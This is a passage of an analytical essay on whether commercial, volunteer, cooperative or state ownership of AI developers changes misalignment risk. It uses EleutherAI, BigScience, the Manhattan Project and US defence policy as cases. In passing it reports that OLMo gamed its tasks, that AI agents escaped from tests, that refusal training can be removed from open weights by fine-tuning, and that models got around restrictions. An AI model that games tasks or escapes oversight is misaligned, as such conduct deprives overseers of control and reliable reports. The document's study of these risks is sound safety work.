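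Rivalry better explains why OpenAI joined the race. In 2015, Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, and OpenAI committed in its 2018 Charter to being a leader in AI capabilities. OpenAI's nonprofit form may have sped up the race, because its mission helped it recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere. Those researchers built the models that later alarmed Google, and some of them left to found Anthropic. The size of this effect is unknown, because another company might have done the same a little later without OpenAI.

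Ownership form did have an effect of its own, mainly after outside money arrived. Staff shares and Microsoft's offer made it much harder for OpenAI's board to resist the staff in 2023. Investors' contracts then added pressure to end the profit cap. However, nonprofit status gave two attorneys general the authority to object when OpenAI planned to give up the Foundation's control, an authority they would not have had over an ordinary company. The Foundation still has control but has not yet publicly used it against the company's commercial interests.

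OpenAI's history is some evidence that capitalism increases misalignment risk, but little evidence that capitalism creates it. In a market economy, OpenAI found the money for frontier AI only among investors who wanted a return, and taking that money weakened the safeguards its founders had designed. But the founders wanted to win the race before they had any investors. A government could have funded them without asking for a share of the profits, but it would probably also have wanted them to beat a rival.

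## AI built by volunteers, cooperatives and public institutions

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published its description of the language model GPT-3, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a chat server for people who wanted to build a similar model and give it away. Their group, EleutherAI, had no investors, no customers and at first no employees. If the profit motive makes developers reckless, a project like this should have been more careful than OpenAI. Charities, universities and hundreds of other volunteers have since built models without selling them, which provides more cases for testing this prediction.

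### Where the people and computers came from

EleutherAI's early members were mostly software engineers and hobbyists. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explain in *EleutherAI* that anyone could join the server, and almost all discussion was public. The group trained its first models on chips that Google lends to researchers. For a larger model, it made a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to break Microsoft's hold on GPT-3. CoreWeave supplied the chips without payment. In return, according to EleutherAI (2021), the group would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", make a version that was cheaper to run, and publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. EleutherAI had already planned to publish the weights, but the deal made publication a condition of getting the chips.

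The result, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion of these numbers, or parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained the model on 96 chips. It was the largest English-language model that anyone could download at the time.

BigScience was bigger and more organised. It began with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to the company Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) reports more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, in 30 working groups. In July 2022 they released the BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages.

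The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has salaried staff and works more like a company laboratory. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes its first OLMo model, released in February 2024. For the latest version, Ai2 published the training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Most companies that release weights don't publish their training data or intermediate versions.

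Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025 after training it on a public supercomputer. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists advisers from a law firm among the team.

Other developers have tried to train models without a supercomputer by pooling machines in different places. Chips in a data centre normally exchange results after every step of training, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for that. In newer methods, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before the groups average their results. The start-up Prime Intellect used such a method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines that about 30 contributors supplied across three continents. These were mostly data-centre machines, not home computers, and Prime Intellect has investors, so INTELLECT-1 is only partly a noncommercial case.

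The number of calculations needed to train a model is roughly six times its parameters times the number of word fragments in its training text. The table applies this rule to five models. The figures for commercial models are outside estimates, and the recent ones are rough.

| Model | Released | Source of computers | Calculations | Largest commercial run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | CoreWeave | 6 × 10²² | 1 × 10²⁴ |
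| BLOOM | July 2022 | French state | 4 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | About 30 contributors | 6 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| OLMo 2 (32 billion parameters) | March 2025 | Ai2, on Google's cloud | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | September 2025 | Swiss state | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

BLOOM came closest to commercial scale, with about a sixth of the computing used to train the largest commercial model of its time. Apertus used about an eightieth as much as the largest commercial model of its time, and less than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier. These models can still perform well for their size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2 as competitive with company models of similar size, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But the companies' best models were far larger, and small models that run on a laptop now outperform BLOOM.

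### Why they published, and who could have refused

EleutherAI's founders took the dangers of AI seriously, and many members considered alignment one of the most important problems of their lifetimes. In 2019, before the group existed, Leahy built a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 but decided not to release it after safety researchers persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. A year later he was helping to build a copy of GPT-3 for anyone to download.

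EleutherAI defended the plan in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued that safety researchers without much money needed a large model to study, and that another model the size of GPT-3 would not end the world, since GPT-3 had been in use for some time without a catastrophe. It also argued that OpenAI had done over 99 percent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed rivals that the method worked. Finally, it said that withholding language models would not protect society from disinformation, because cheaper tools for it already existed.

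Much of this was reasonable for a group that was behind. Researchers did use the models, and studying a system's internal workings requires access to its weights. But the claim about damage assumes that the most dangerous users can afford to train their own models. It applies much less to somebody who could never have built GPT-NeoX but can download it. In *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy also told VentureBeat that cheap convincing text was coming "whether we release a model or not". Altman told Musk something similar about advanced AI in 2015, and anyone can reason this way with or without a profit motive.

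It is hard to say who could have stopped EleutherAI from releasing the weights. Members could object, and some outsiders did, but no board or regulator had a veto. CoreWeave could have withdrawn its chips, but it wanted the weights published. EleutherAI offered the model through a paid service run by CoreWeave and a partner a week before publishing the weights, which left little time to act on anything users found.

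Black and colleagues admit that they designed the model partly to write computer code but never tested how well it did so, because they had underestimated the difficulty and cost of the tests. They also disclosed a mistake in the model's structure that they found when training was too far along to restart. Smaller experiments suggested that the mistake was harmless. The group released the model without the coding tests even though no competitor was forcing it to hurry, so a shortage of money, like competition, can lead developers to test less.

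BigScience's members wrote an ethical charter and asked some owners of text, such as the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use it. Fluent speakers of each language set the filters that removed spam. Le Scao and colleagues deliberately did not filter by content, leaving decisions about content to the people who chose the sources. They released BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, though this restrains only people who fear a lawsuit. However, Phang and colleagues note that BigScience paid little or no attention to technical alignment or existential risk.

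The Swiss team behind Apertus removed text from websites that had told AI companies' crawlers to keep out, even if the sites had done so after the text was collected. Schneier on Security calls Apertus the best example of AI in the democratic public interest. The model probably treats writers more fairly than most commercial ones do, but respecting copyright doesn't make a model's goals easier to control.

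BigScience and EleutherAI were careful about the issues their participants already cared about. Linguists and social scientists at BigScience protected languages and authors, and EleutherAI's members ran reading groups on alignment. The absence of shareholders alone doesn't explain either concern.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that Ai2's OLMo was among the models that gamed their tasks. But because Ai2 releases OLMo's intermediate versions, outsiders can train from them and find out which training stage introduced the fault. They can't do that with a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

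### Removing dangerous knowledge

EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Companies had begun to release strong models themselves, so the group turned from supplying models to studying them. One question it studied was how to make a model safe after its developer has lost control of it.

A company usually trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the model's weights can remove those refusals with a little more training, often within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. EleutherAI did this work with the UK's AI Security Institute, and CoreWeave again donated chips.

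O'Brien and colleagues first used a program to search more than 400 million documents for terms common in papers related to biological weapons. They kept documents with fewer than two such terms. In the fuller version of the filter, a small AI model read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data.

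Models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of relevant biology, and their general abilities barely changed. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering with up to 10,000 steps of extra training on 300 million word fragments of the missing material. The filtered models improved but still scored lower on the test than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few dozen or a few hundred steps.

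The protection has gaps. The filtered models could use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a model with a search engine could look up much of the missing information. A determined attacker could also train the model for longer, although good training material might be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse. Misalignment is about tendencies, so filtering may limit what a misaligned model can do without changing its aims.

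EleutherAI's nonprofit status did help with this research. In a post of the same title, EleutherAI argued that companies have the computers for such experiments but avoid publishing details of their training data, because rivals could copy them and copyright owners could sue. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back the filtered dataset out of caution. EleutherAI had once argued for publishing nearly everything, but it lost little by keeping this dataset private.

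### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw, within days, the update that made ChatGPT flatter users because the model ran on computers it controlled. EleutherAI, which publishes its models, could only have released a better one and asked people to switch. O'Brien and colleagues quote a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a published model.

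This makes open release a commons problem. The developer gains credit, users gain a free tool, and everyone shares the risk. Most commons can recover from damage, as when fish may return to a lake after fishing stops, but the most capable public model can only get better. A developer that publishes something weaker than what is already public therefore adds little risk, which supports EleutherAI's decision in 2022. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability decides for everyone that the ability will be public.

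Carlsmith's point that more developers raise the chance of a reckless one applies to careful developers too. Suppose ten groups each hold a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

With one group it would be 5 percent. The same arithmetic applies to O'Neill's proposal for an AI commons under many overlapping bodies, so the commons would need a rule that no member could publish weights alone.

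Companies release weights too, including Chinese companies that hope to win users. Their open models are much closer to the frontier than the volunteers' models, so volunteers are not the main source of this risk today. But a volunteer project serves the public and earns its reputation by publishing, so keeping a model private is harder for it than for a company. Pooled training is also harder to regulate, because regulators can inspect or shut down one large data centre more easily than machines in a dozen countries.

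### What worker or member ownership would change

None of these projects is a cooperative. A worker cooperative is owned by its staff, who usually have one vote each and share its surplus, and a member cooperative is owned by its customers. READ-COOP, whose owners include archives and universities, sells AI that reads old handwriting, but no cooperative has trained a model near the commercial frontier. Investors are unlikely to put billions into a firm that gives them no votes.

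Cooperative ownership would remove outside shareholders and the founder who stands to gain billions, but the members would still want to sell their products. A worker-owner depends on one firm for her wages and often has much of her savings in it, whereas a shareholder can spread his money across many firms. She therefore has reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt the firm, but also to vote against anything that would stop its income.

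In the earlier invented case, a developer gains $10 billion by releasing an agent a year early, at a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If the disaster would kill everyone, a cooperative's size could change how its members vote. US regulators value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so avoiding a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is worth roughly $10,000 to a typical member. In a cooperative of 5,000 staff, a year's delay would cost each member $2 million, and a selfish member would vote to release. With more than a million members sharing the loss, the delay would cost each less than $10,000, and a selfish member would vote to wait. Members who also considered the risk to their children would vote to wait in a smaller cooperative. A cooperative of users or citizens should therefore be more cautious than a cooperative of engineers, if its members understand the risk.

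Direct evidence on safety in worker-owned firms is thin. The best-known comparisons come from plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest, some of them worker-owned. The worker-owned mills appear to have had accident records no better than those of ordinary mills, and possibly worse, although researchers expected them to be safer because the people at risk ran them. Worker-owners may have reported a larger share of their injuries. Even so, the comparison is not encouraging, because an AI disaster would mostly harm people outside the firm, whom members have less reason to protect.

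When prices fell, the same cooperative mills tended to cut everyone's pay, while ordinary mills cut jobs. A cooperative laboratory might also get through a year's pause by cutting pay, but its members would find it much harder to vote to shut down its main product for good.

In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The contract was a tiny part of Google's business, so the signatories risked little of their income. OpenAI's staff had far more at stake when they sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023. All members of a worker-owned cooperative would be in a similar position to OpenAI's staff, unless the cooperative had other income.

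### A volunteer project with frontier-scale computing

The noncommercial projects raced less than companies did. EleutherAI left its first two models in storage for months before releasing them, and BigScience spent much of its time on permissions and languages. But neither could have overtaken OpenAI, so their patience is weak evidence of what they would have done if they could. EleutherAI was also proud that three of its models had each been the largest open model of its kind, and its server had a channel for fast research.

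If a donor had given EleutherAI as much computing power as any company had in 2021, with no conditions, the group would have had no need for revenue, no investors and no staff shares. It could have stopped without going bankrupt. But only profit would clearly have disappeared from Carlsmith's list of seven temptations. Members would still have enjoyed prestige and the thrill of making something work. One member, looking back on the group's first year, remembered building "the next big thing" because it would be fun.

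Volunteers, cooperatives and public institutions would face the same technical problem as other developers: they would train their models on proxies and might not notice a hidden fault. Publishing their training records would help outsiders find one. But Phang and colleagues report that volunteers lose interest and deliver work late or not at all, which makes them poorly suited to months of safety testing. Even a project without customers may have a deadline, because loans of computers end on a fixed date.

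If EleutherAI built the largest model, its arguments for release would no longer apply, because they depended on larger models already existing elsewhere. It anticipated this and wrote that it would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters. To keep that promise, it would have to change from an open chat server into a secure laboratory, with vetted staff, private channels and protection against theft. Somebody would also need the authority to overrule the volunteers. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and a capable agent could likewise escape during training, before anyone had decided whether to publish it.

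If the project did all this, companies would still see that a larger model was possible and try to match it. The project's work could alarm them, as OpenAI's later alarmed Google, and draw volunteers into a race they didn't want. A promise to pause would protect people only while the companies were behind.

The experiment turns out slightly better if BigScience gets the computers, because a public body controls its machines and could refuse to continue the run. No public body had that power over EleutherAI. But the official who allocates computing time would need to know that the model was dangerous, and a government that owned the most powerful AI in the world might have its own reasons to keep it running.

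## State ownership and military development

While secretly building the atomic bomb during the Second World War, the United States government had to decide whether to continue a project that its own scientists feared might destroy the world. Nobody stood to make a fortune from the bomb, so the case shows how a state laboratory treats an extinction risk when profit plays little part.

### The fear that the air would burn

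In July 1942 physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to design a bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller wanted to use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger one, in which light atoms fuse and release energy. But a bomb hot enough for that might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

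Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but it fits better with the Berkeley meeting a year earlier. They decided to continue while having the risk calculated, because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. According to Physics Today, Compton recalled agreeing that they also needed more experiments, since nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would react.

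Bethe said that he had never believed a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and he soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses, and hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin analyzed this process in a report that deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react almost every time they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They came closest just above 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. Even so, they wrote that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

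People often cite this report as proof that the scientists checked before they acted. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, a year after the first bomb test, at the Trinity site in New Mexico, but Konopinski had already persuaded his colleagues by the time of the test. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets that night on whether the bomb would destroy the world.

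In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. She also reported the level of risk at which he would have stopped the project. Nautilus puts it at three in a million, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* puts it at slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower. Bethe called the story nonsense because the physics made atmospheric ignition impossible, so there was no probability to estimate.

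The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced a figure like three in a million. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did regard a risk of about that size as the limit of what the war justified. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Even the most cautious social planner in Growiec and Prettner's economic calculations would accept a risk about three times as large.

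Compton apparently chose the limit himself. He had already kept another danger from the president of the University of Chicago, where Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field in 1942. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Compton's explanation that the president could only have said no. The people living near the Trinity site had no warning of the test, and the government kept the ignition report classified until 1973.

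The Manhattan Project deserves some credit for how it handled the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A scientist raised the concern, his superiors took it seriously, and competent people tried to show that it could happen. But the people who judged the risk also wanted the bomb. Germany, the reason for the hurry, surrendered two months before the test, and the test went ahead as President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. Because the calculation came out well, the case doesn't show whether the army would have accepted an unfavorable result.

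A state laboratory could also be wrong about whether an AI agent has a hidden goal. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute much. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists knew which equations to use, but nobody has an equation for whether an AI agent has a hidden goal.

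### Public operators and the law

Breaches of pollution and safety rules are common enough to compare across owners, while extinction risks are too rare. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compares breaches of two federal laws at publicly and privately owned American facilities. It uses records for more than 3,000 power plants, over 1,000 hospitals and about 4,200 water utilities. Its statistical models allow for other differences between the facilities, such as size.

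| | Publicly owned facilities, compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| The same facilities committing high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| The same facilities paying a fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities' violations of health standards | 14% more |
| Water utilities failing to monitor their water properly | 29% more likely |
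| Water utilities facing formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

The differences in violations and fines are substantial, while the difference in formal enforcement against water utilities is small. Konisky and Teodoro attribute these differences mainly to incentives. When a company is fined, it loses money and its owners can dismiss the managers. A town's water department would pass the fine on to residents, the people the law protects, so regulators see less point in imposing one. The department can also complain to elected politicians, who may not want to raise water bills to pay for new equipment.

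A nationalised AI laboratory could be harder to police than public water utilities. Most public water systems belong to local governments, and state or federal officials inspect them. A national laboratory would share an owner with its inspectors. The United States had this arrangement for nuclear power until the mid-1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated them, and Congress split it up because critics thought it regulated them badly. The nuclear weapons plants stayed largely under their owner's supervision. At Rocky Flats, a government plutonium plant near Denver, it took an FBI raid in 1989 to expose illegal handling of waste. The contractor paid $18.5 million in fines, and prosecutors charged no officials.

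The profit motive does not always make a dangerous plant less safe. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examines American reactors after many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's 103 reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Hausman compared changes in unplanned shutdowns, fires, worker radiation doses and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same years. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and it improved on some measures.

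The likely reason is that a closed reactor earns nothing. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in revenue each day it is shut. Under regulated prices, a utility could often recover much of its costs from customers whether or not the plant ran well.

This study is a limited test of public ownership because most of the sellers were investor-owned too. It compares weaker and stronger profit motives under the same outside regulator, which kept inspectors permanently at the plants and could close the plants. AI companies have no such regulator. Hausman's measures also cover small failures that cost the owner money, whereas a meltdown would cost the public far more than the owner could pay. Together, the two studies support independent inspection more than they support either public or private ownership.

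Even partial state ownership can create a conflict of interest. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, and warns that a state with a stake may become less willing to investigate the company. The conflict would be much larger under Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for half-public ownership. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would then cost the Treasury more than $60 billion. Kalash would put any stake in a separate public fund with few or no votes. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but a fund without votes could not stop a dangerous training run, and the power to do so is the main reason to want public ownership if the worry is loss of control.

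### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US defence department, set out its AI strategy in a 9 January memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He described military AI as a race and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so he may have meant AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or only models that fit military needs imperfectly. The instruction to put speed first applies in either case.

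Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting and hiring rules, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven leading projects develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. He also ordered staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

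Hegseth told officials to fund or drop projects mainly according to figures on usage and impact. A mediocre system can have high usage if commanders have orders to use it. Inkstick, a magazine critical of the policy, concludes that the department now measures success by how quickly it adopts AI and no longer by reliability. That goes a little too far, because Hegseth also asked for measures of mission impact.

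Hegseth modeled this approach on the private sector. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he praised small competing teams as the main driver of commercial AI and ordered the department to copy them. A state body with no shareholders can therefore choose to reproduce the pressures that critics blame on capitalism. It also faces a pressure that companies lack, because its rivals might use their weapons against it.

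The government partly changed course within six months. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June. An executive order created a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release, and a national security memorandum required rigorous testing of AI systems while still demanding faster adoption. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence of models getting around their restrictions, and to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The government remained interested in the race, and the memorandum let it end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy.

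That provision followed a dispute with Anthropic. In his January memo Hegseth had ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March Hegseth used two laws to declare the company a supply chain risk, which barred it from defence contracts. In August a federal court in California found one of the designations unlawful, calling it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

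The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Claude had once refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers would die if a model refused to cooperate in battle. The majority found this fear reasonable and did not require evidence that Anthropic meant any harm. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

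The department's worry is itself about alignment, since it wants a machine that does what its operator intends. But Anthropic's limits would have reduced the damage that a misaligned model could do. A model with hidden goals is much less dangerous without control over weapons, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of opportunity among its three conditions for loss of control. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a ban.

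Evidence from other armed forces comes mostly from reporters and the battlefield. In 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds approving each target, though they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied that a machine identified its targets and said analysts checked them independently. In Ukraine, both sides jam drones' radio links, so engineers have built drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

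None of these systems had goals of its own, but the cases are relevant to misalignment because they show military pressure reducing human control without demand from customers or shareholders. An army may reasonably accept an error-prone tool if the alternative is losing a battle. With a more capable system, the same decision would hand control to the system when people had the least time to check it.

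### Arguments over nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman sees "capitalist nihilism" in people who keep building it anyway. He adds that outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to inflate the companies' value.

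The Manhattan Project strengthens his point in one respect, because Hubinger's estimate is more than 30,000 times the risk that Compton reportedly thought acceptable, though one is a personal judgement and the other supposedly came from a calculation. It also complicates his point, because the physicists who built the bomb carried on while they were unsure too, and they did so out of fear of a rival, with no shares to lose.

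The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry in May 2026. *Kopi Time E178*, a podcast episode from DBS, the Singapore bank where Baig is chief economist, lists their reasons as public safety, strategic importance, fairness and a "common imperative". They compare AI to nuclear power, which governments control because it can supply electricity or destroy cities. Their safety concern is chiefly that advanced AI might fall into the wrong hands, and public ownership could reduce that risk by keeping models off the open market. It would help less with a system that nobody controls, because a state would train its models with the same unreliable methods.

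Ivo Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, comes closest to arguing from loss of control. A former US ambassador to NATO, he wrote just after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had escaped from tests. He thinks every company and government able to slow down has persuaded itself that restraint would only help someone less careful. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he calls outlandish, because the EU has shown it takes regulation and safety seriously.

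An owner that put safety first would be valuable, but Anthropic is now far too expensive for the EU to buy. It was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, around ten times the EU's annual budget. Buying it would also give the EU no control over OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers. If an EU-owned Anthropic stopped development to be careful, it would be in much the same position as LawZero, safe itself but unable to slow anyone else.

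Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if investors desert them, when buying them would cost less. They hope that the government could then align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. But the government would also acquire the companies' chips, and could pool them for a larger training run than any single company had managed.

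Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes full state ownership, partial stakes and profit-sharing deals. Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work, and that if the government part-owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical solutions to support. He would rely instead on broad taxes and general regulation. His case is mostly about innovation and freedom. Someone who fears losing control of AI might see slower innovation as a benefit of nationalisation, though fewer independent teams could also mean fewer approaches to safety.

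Vikram Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds to Baig and Annett. He divides the AI industry into frontier models, infrastructure such as chips and data centres, and the many firms that build products on top. He thinks the safety argument for state ownership applies mainly to frontier models, and even there he expects state ownership to slow progress. In the text that The Business Times printed, he concludes that the state should "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown and act as referee for the rest, requiring tests before risky systems go into use.

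Khanna concedes that nationalised laboratories might produce safer AI because bureaucracies favour caution. Neither side gives evidence for this, and the available evidence is a reason not to rely on it. Public utilities broke environmental rules more often than private ones, and the defence department listed testing among its obstacles. Soviet weapons plants are another reason for doubt. Bureaucracies are cautious when officials expect to be punished for mistakes, but in a race officials may also expect punishment if they cause delays.

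### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Khanna's main objection to the nuclear comparison is that governments can fence off uranium and inspect the plants that enrich it, whereas AI models are files, and millions of laptops already hold some. This is right about published models but weaker for the next frontier model, because training it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments could control chips as they do uranium until training ends, but running a copy after that takes far less hardware.

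A more serious difference is that a warhead has no aims. Nuclear security is mostly about who may use the weapon, and ownership helps to settle that. But even the rightful owner of a misaligned AI system may be unable to control it. The fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere is a closer parallel to misalignment than the bomb itself, because ignition would have been equally fatal whoever owned the bomb and whatever they intended.

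The record of state ownership is also less reassuring than Daalder suggests. States kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, yet the world's stockpile reached roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which completed most of the steps needed to detonate.

Daalder credits global regulation as well as state ownership, and regulation deserves much of the credit. But international inspectors mainly check civilian nuclear material in countries without the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the recognised nuclear powers to open their military programmes to inspection. If AI followed this model, the most dangerous systems would be in military laboratories, with the least outside supervision.

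He also recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Daalder says it failed because it asked the only nuclear power to give up its advantage. But the Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until an inspection system was working, while the Soviets would have to stop their own programme and accept inspectors first. A country leading in AI could expect the same objection to any offer to slow down later.

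### Secrecy, fewer competitors and national rivalry

The best argument for state ownership as a protection against loss of control is that it could end the race among American laboratories. A government that merged them could pause them all at once, and none would lose customers to another. The danger is that the merged laboratory would become a national champion and its rivalry with other countries would grow more hostile.

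The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to compare the effects of having fewer teams and greater enmity between them. When no team knows how capable any team is, which is roughly the effect of perfect secrecy, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects, enmity could rise to 1.25 before safety fell below its original level. At 1.25, each side would consider a rival's victory worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyze enmity that high. By this simple calculation, merging the laboratories improves safety unless enmity between the two countries exceeds 1.25, assuming that the merger leaves only two contenders in the world.

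Secrecy works less neatly in practice than in the model. The Manhattan Project didn't tell the public, who might have objected, that its scientists had considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. It failed to hide the bomb from the Soviet Union, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the design. After the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders spent six days inside OpenAI and published an account that differed from the first reports. If a classified laboratory had lost control of its agents, the government would probably have chosen the investigators and kept their findings secret.

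Secrecy also makes it easier to silence critics. By 1949 Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb because he thought it would start an arms race. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, partly because of that opposition. An engineer who leaves a secret state programme may break the law by explaining why, whereas one who leaves a company can warn the public or join a competitor.

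The United States had no nuclear rival from 1945 to 1949, and during that time it gave the hydrogen bomb fairly low priority. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed, against the advice of the scientific committee that Oppenheimer chaired.

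## What Soviet disasters show about risk without private profit

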